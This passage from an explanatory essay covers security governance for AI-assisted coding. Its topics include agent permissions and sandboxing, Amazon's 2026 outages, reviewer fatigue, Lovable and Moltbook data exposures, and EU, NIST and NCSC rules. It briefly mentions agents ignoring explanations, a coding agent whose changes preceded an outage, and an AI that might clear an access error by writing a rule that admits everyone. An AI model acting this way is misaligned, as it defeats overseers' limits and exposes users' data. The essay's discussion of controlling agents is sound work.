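A company can also limit what agents are allowed to do. An agent running under an engineer's account can usually do anything the engineer can, including deleting a live database. Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity, according to an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, gave to The Register (relayed in Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*). The logs then attribute an action to an agent working on Brandwine's behalf rather than to Brandwine himself. Separate identities let a company give an agent fewer permissions than its owner has. They also create a record of AI use that doesn't depend on developers declaring it, though the record won't include code pasted in from a chatbot.

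Brandwine said that explaining to an agent why an action would cause an outage worked much better than forbidding it. But agents can ignore explanations, so explanations can't replace hard limits. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises always running agents in a sandbox, which controls what they can reach. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*.

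Other rules limit the damage after approval. With gradual release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its customers, watches for errors, and then extends it to the rest. This works well for a checkout page that crashes but does little about the invoice flaw, which produces no errors.

If something goes wrong, the company needs to trace the incident to a particular change and find out why the checks missed it. Amazon has reviewed its failures this way for more than two decades, in a process it calls Correction of Error.

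### Amazon's outages

Amazon tested several of these rules in early 2026, though the company and the press disagree about much of what happened. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported in February that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour outage the previous December after engineers let the coding agent Kiro make changes. Amazon replied that the disruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. Even so, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

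According to GeekWire, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon had acknowledged a second AWS incident. Amazon called the report of a second incident "entirely false".

On 2 March, Amazon's retail site showed customers the wrong delivery times at checkout, which caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The company's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers, according to NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents. On 5 March the site and app failed for about six hours, and customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in that outage. According to the documents, the cause was a change that someone had deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

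Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents at Amazon in one week and saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March. The first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

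The Financial Times reported that Amazon would now require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. This rule is the best-known part of the story, but it may never have existed. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied it to Fortune. Amazon also said in a public correction that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

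In the same correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concluded that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, was sceptical of the distinction between an AI that writes bad code and one that gives an engineer bad advice.

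The internal documents describe restrictions broader than the disputed sign-off rule. For 90 days, about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect customers would be subject to what Treadwell called "controlled friction". Engineers would have to get two people to review a change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the plan and Amazon's denial of the sign-off rule. The two are compatible because the reset applied to changes in important systems, whether or not an AI had helped.

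### What the outages say about the rules

If Amazon's account is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented either of the two largest reported failures. The 2 March failure involved advice from an AI but no AI-written code, and on 5 March someone skipped the approval process. A rule requiring sign-off for AI-assisted changes might have caught the first, but only if the engineer counted reading an AI's advice as assistance. Rules for the whole system, like those in the reset, would have applied in both cases.

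The outage on 5 March also shows that an approval process protects a system only if people can't deploy without it. A second reviewer slows the process, which gives a hurried engineer more reason to bypass it. Amazon would therefore gain more from software that blocks unapproved changes from being deployed than from another approval that people can skip.

Gradual release might have reduced the losses even without approval. If the change had gone to 1% of customers for the same six hours, and orders had failed in proportion, about 63,000 orders would have been lost instead of 6.3 million.

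It would be hard to tell from the number of outages whether the reset worked. A company is most likely to tighten its rules just after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably have been better anyway. The outages were also reliability failures, so even a real fall in their number would be weak evidence of better security.

### When approval becomes a formality

Brandwine doubts that people can keep approving an agent's actions carefully. He told The Register that they will "do a good job" at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them to hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day but gradually stop responding, because nearly all the alarms are false and each one ignored without harm makes the next easier to ignore.

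He would make people responsible for what their agents do, even when nobody approved each step. If his agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, he says, the outage is his responsibility. Automated limits and complete logs would replace the person who gives final approval. Hembree points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action.

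Brandwine's argument is strongest for small, frequent approvals, such as letting an agent run one more command. It applies less to a weekly review of a change to the payment system, where the reviewer has time and expects problems. Making someone responsible also doesn't give them a new way to find flaws. Kenton Varda was plainly responsible for Cloudflare's login library, but it still shipped without a basic check.

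Senior engineers are also scarce. Suppose two of them can each spare ten hours a week for reviews, and the rest of the team produces 60 AI-assisted changes a week. They would have 20 minutes per change if they had to approve all 60, but two hours per change if they only had to approve the ten most sensitive.

But the second rule works only if the company recognises the sensitive changes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a senior engineer finds 30% of vulnerabilities in 20 minutes and 60% in two hours. If the company identifies all the sensitive changes, the seniors catch twice as many of the vulnerabilities in them as they would in 20-minute reviews. If it identifies only half, they catch 60% of the vulnerabilities in that half and none in the other, or about 30% overall. That is no better than spending 20 minutes on every change, and the less sensitive changes get no senior review.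 A company should therefore check how often it misclassifies changes before relying on this rule.

Labels also go out of date when a prototype becomes a product, and a yearly review of labels could miss this for months. Keeping prototypes away from the customer database helps here too, because a developer who wants real data has to request a higher tier, which is a natural time for a security review. This restriction wouldn't help if customers typed their own data into a demonstration.

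Staff cuts and performance targets can make careful review harder. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Techzine reports that several engineers told the Financial Times they had more urgent incidents each day after the cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption.

Some parts of Amazon had also measured engineers' AI use by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or their throughput by the number of code changes and reviews. In the October memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls these measures deeply flawed and prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes, but says the measures have correlated well with results so far. As targets, they would discourage careful review, because a reviewer who spends two hours on one change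 looks less productive than one who approves six in the same time.

### What surveys say about pressure

Much of the survey evidence on how companies handle risky code comes from firms that sell security tools. Checkmarx, which sells code scanners, found that 75% of firms frequently or sometimes deploy code they know is vulnerable, according to SC Magazine UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real*. The figure covers all code, whether or not AI wrote it, and some of the flaws may have been too minor to delay a release. If the figure is even roughly right, many vulnerabilities ship because somebody decided to accept them, and a better scanner wouldn't change that decision.

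Aikido, another security vendor, found that one in five security chiefs reported a major incident caused by AI-generated code, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. *The VibeSec Reckoning* lists the same finding as AI-generated code causing one in five enterprise breaches, which is a much stronger claim. If 100 companies each had five breaches, and 20 of the companies traced one breach to AI-generated code, one security chief in five would report such a breach. But AI-generated code would have caused only 20 of the 500 breaches, or 4%.

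The original figure also depends on companies being able to trace an incident to generated code, which is difficult without good records. *The VibeSec Reckoning* cites Georgia Tech researchers who attributed 35 vulnerabilities published in March 2026 to AI-generated code. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only cases where the AI left some trace.

*The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nearly all security chiefs are worried and that a third still rely on manual code review before launch. The figures appear to come from Salt Security, which sells protection for the interfaces between programs. Manual review could mean that a specialist spends a day on each payment change or that someone skims everything, so the figure is weak evidence of how well these companies are protected.

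### Apps that nobody approved

Approval rules can't protect software that never enters the company's repositories. *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* describes employees who have never written code but now use AI to build applications that go into real use without security review. They may not know that their company has approval rules, let alone which tier their application belongs in.

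Lovable is a service that builds web applications from a written description. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, and a colleague examined 1,645 applications made with Lovable. In 170 of them, anyone could read information about users, such as names and email addresses.

The fault was in how the applications used their databases. In a traditional web application, the browser requests data from the server, which controls what is returned. In these applications, the browser queried the database directly, using a key that every visitor received. This is safe if each table has a rule limiting which rows a visitor may see, such as only those belonging to the logged-in user. If the rules are missing or too loose, the application looks and works the same, but a visitor can take the key from the web page and request everyone's rows.

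According to the flaw's public record, CVE-2025-48757, Lovable disputes it, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Many of those customers chose Lovable because they couldn't write or read such code, so they were responsible for approving code they couldn't check.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had the same kind of fault in early 2026. Its founder had said publicly that he wrote none of the code. The database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, about 35,000 people's email addresses, and private messages between agents. Even a brief security review would probably have caught this, since the test is to take the key from the page and request another user's data.

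When nobody reviews the code, the service that hosts the application can provide some protection. It could refuse all access to a database table until someone writes a rule allowing it. A missing rule would then cause an error that the builder sees, instead of silently exposing everyone's data. The builder might ask the AI to make the error go away, and the AI might write a rule that lets everybody in. But the host could at least warn about a rule that broad, which is much easier to detect than a missing access check in ordinary program code.

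### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to build in security from the design stage, as Lawfare explains. Every product must meet the same basic requirements, which manufacturers apply according to their own assessment of the product's risks. More sensitive classes of product are subject to stricter rules about who checks that they meet the requirements.

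| Class | Examples | Who checks the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, photo editors | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Password managers, browsers, operating systems, software that manages identities and access | The manufacturer, if it follows an approved standard; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | An outside body |
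| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or an official certification scheme if the European Commission requires it |

Like the top levels of the aviation standard, the higher classes mostly add independent checking. But they classify whole products, not pieces of code. A general-purpose cryptographic library has no class, although many products in the higher classes depend on one. The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and it puts lighter duties on foundations and similar organisations that support open-source projects. It generally doesn't cover ordinary websites either, unless a product cannot work without the site.

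Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the first duties on manufacturers began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Good records of which change went into which version make those deadlines much easier to meet. Most of the other duties, including a ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, begin on 11 December 2027. Some of the firms that told Checkmarx they knowingly deploy vulnerable code could then be breaking the law.

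The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in 2022. The framework lists recommended practices, such as assigning security roles, protecting code from unauthorised changes and finding the root causes of vulnerabilities. NIST advises organisations to weigh risk and cost when choosing how to apply the framework, and to assess high-risk areas such as login, access control and sensitive data more rigorously. Each organisation decides whether people, tools or both should examine the code. A companion document from 2024 covers AI, but mainly how to develop AI models securely.

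Neither the Act nor the framework makes a company's duties depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The NCSC, however, advises against using vibe coding for software that handles sensitive personal data or secrets such as passwords and access tokens, according to Security.NL's *VK adviseert tegen gebruik van vibe coding voor gevoelige data en secrets* ("UK advises against using vibe coding for sensitive data and secrets"). It considers vibe coding fine for demonstrations and proofs of concept, and gives login code for a public website as one example of a case that needs far more care. The NCSC is concerned about missing safeguards rather than AI itself, and expects that what seems risky now could be routine within a year.

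In March 2026 Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, wrote that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations but could eventually be safer than today's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists his recommendations, which include having AI review all code, whoever wrote it, and hosting it on platforms that limit the harm bad code can do. NCSC research cited by ITPro helps explain the interest in automation. Defects per line have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems has doubled every 42 months on average, so the number of defects has doubled at the same rate. But the NCSC concedes that "no one yet knows exactly" which safeguards will be needed, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

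These rules allow very different approval policies. StrongDM, whose developers don't read their code, sells software that controls access to other companies' systems, so its product would probably belong in class I. Neither the Act nor NIST's framework explicitly requires a person to read the code, so the company could in principle satisfy both with thorough testing and good records. It would find the NCSC's advice harder to follow, because the agency would be especially reluctant to accept unread code in software that handles other companies' passwords and access tokens.
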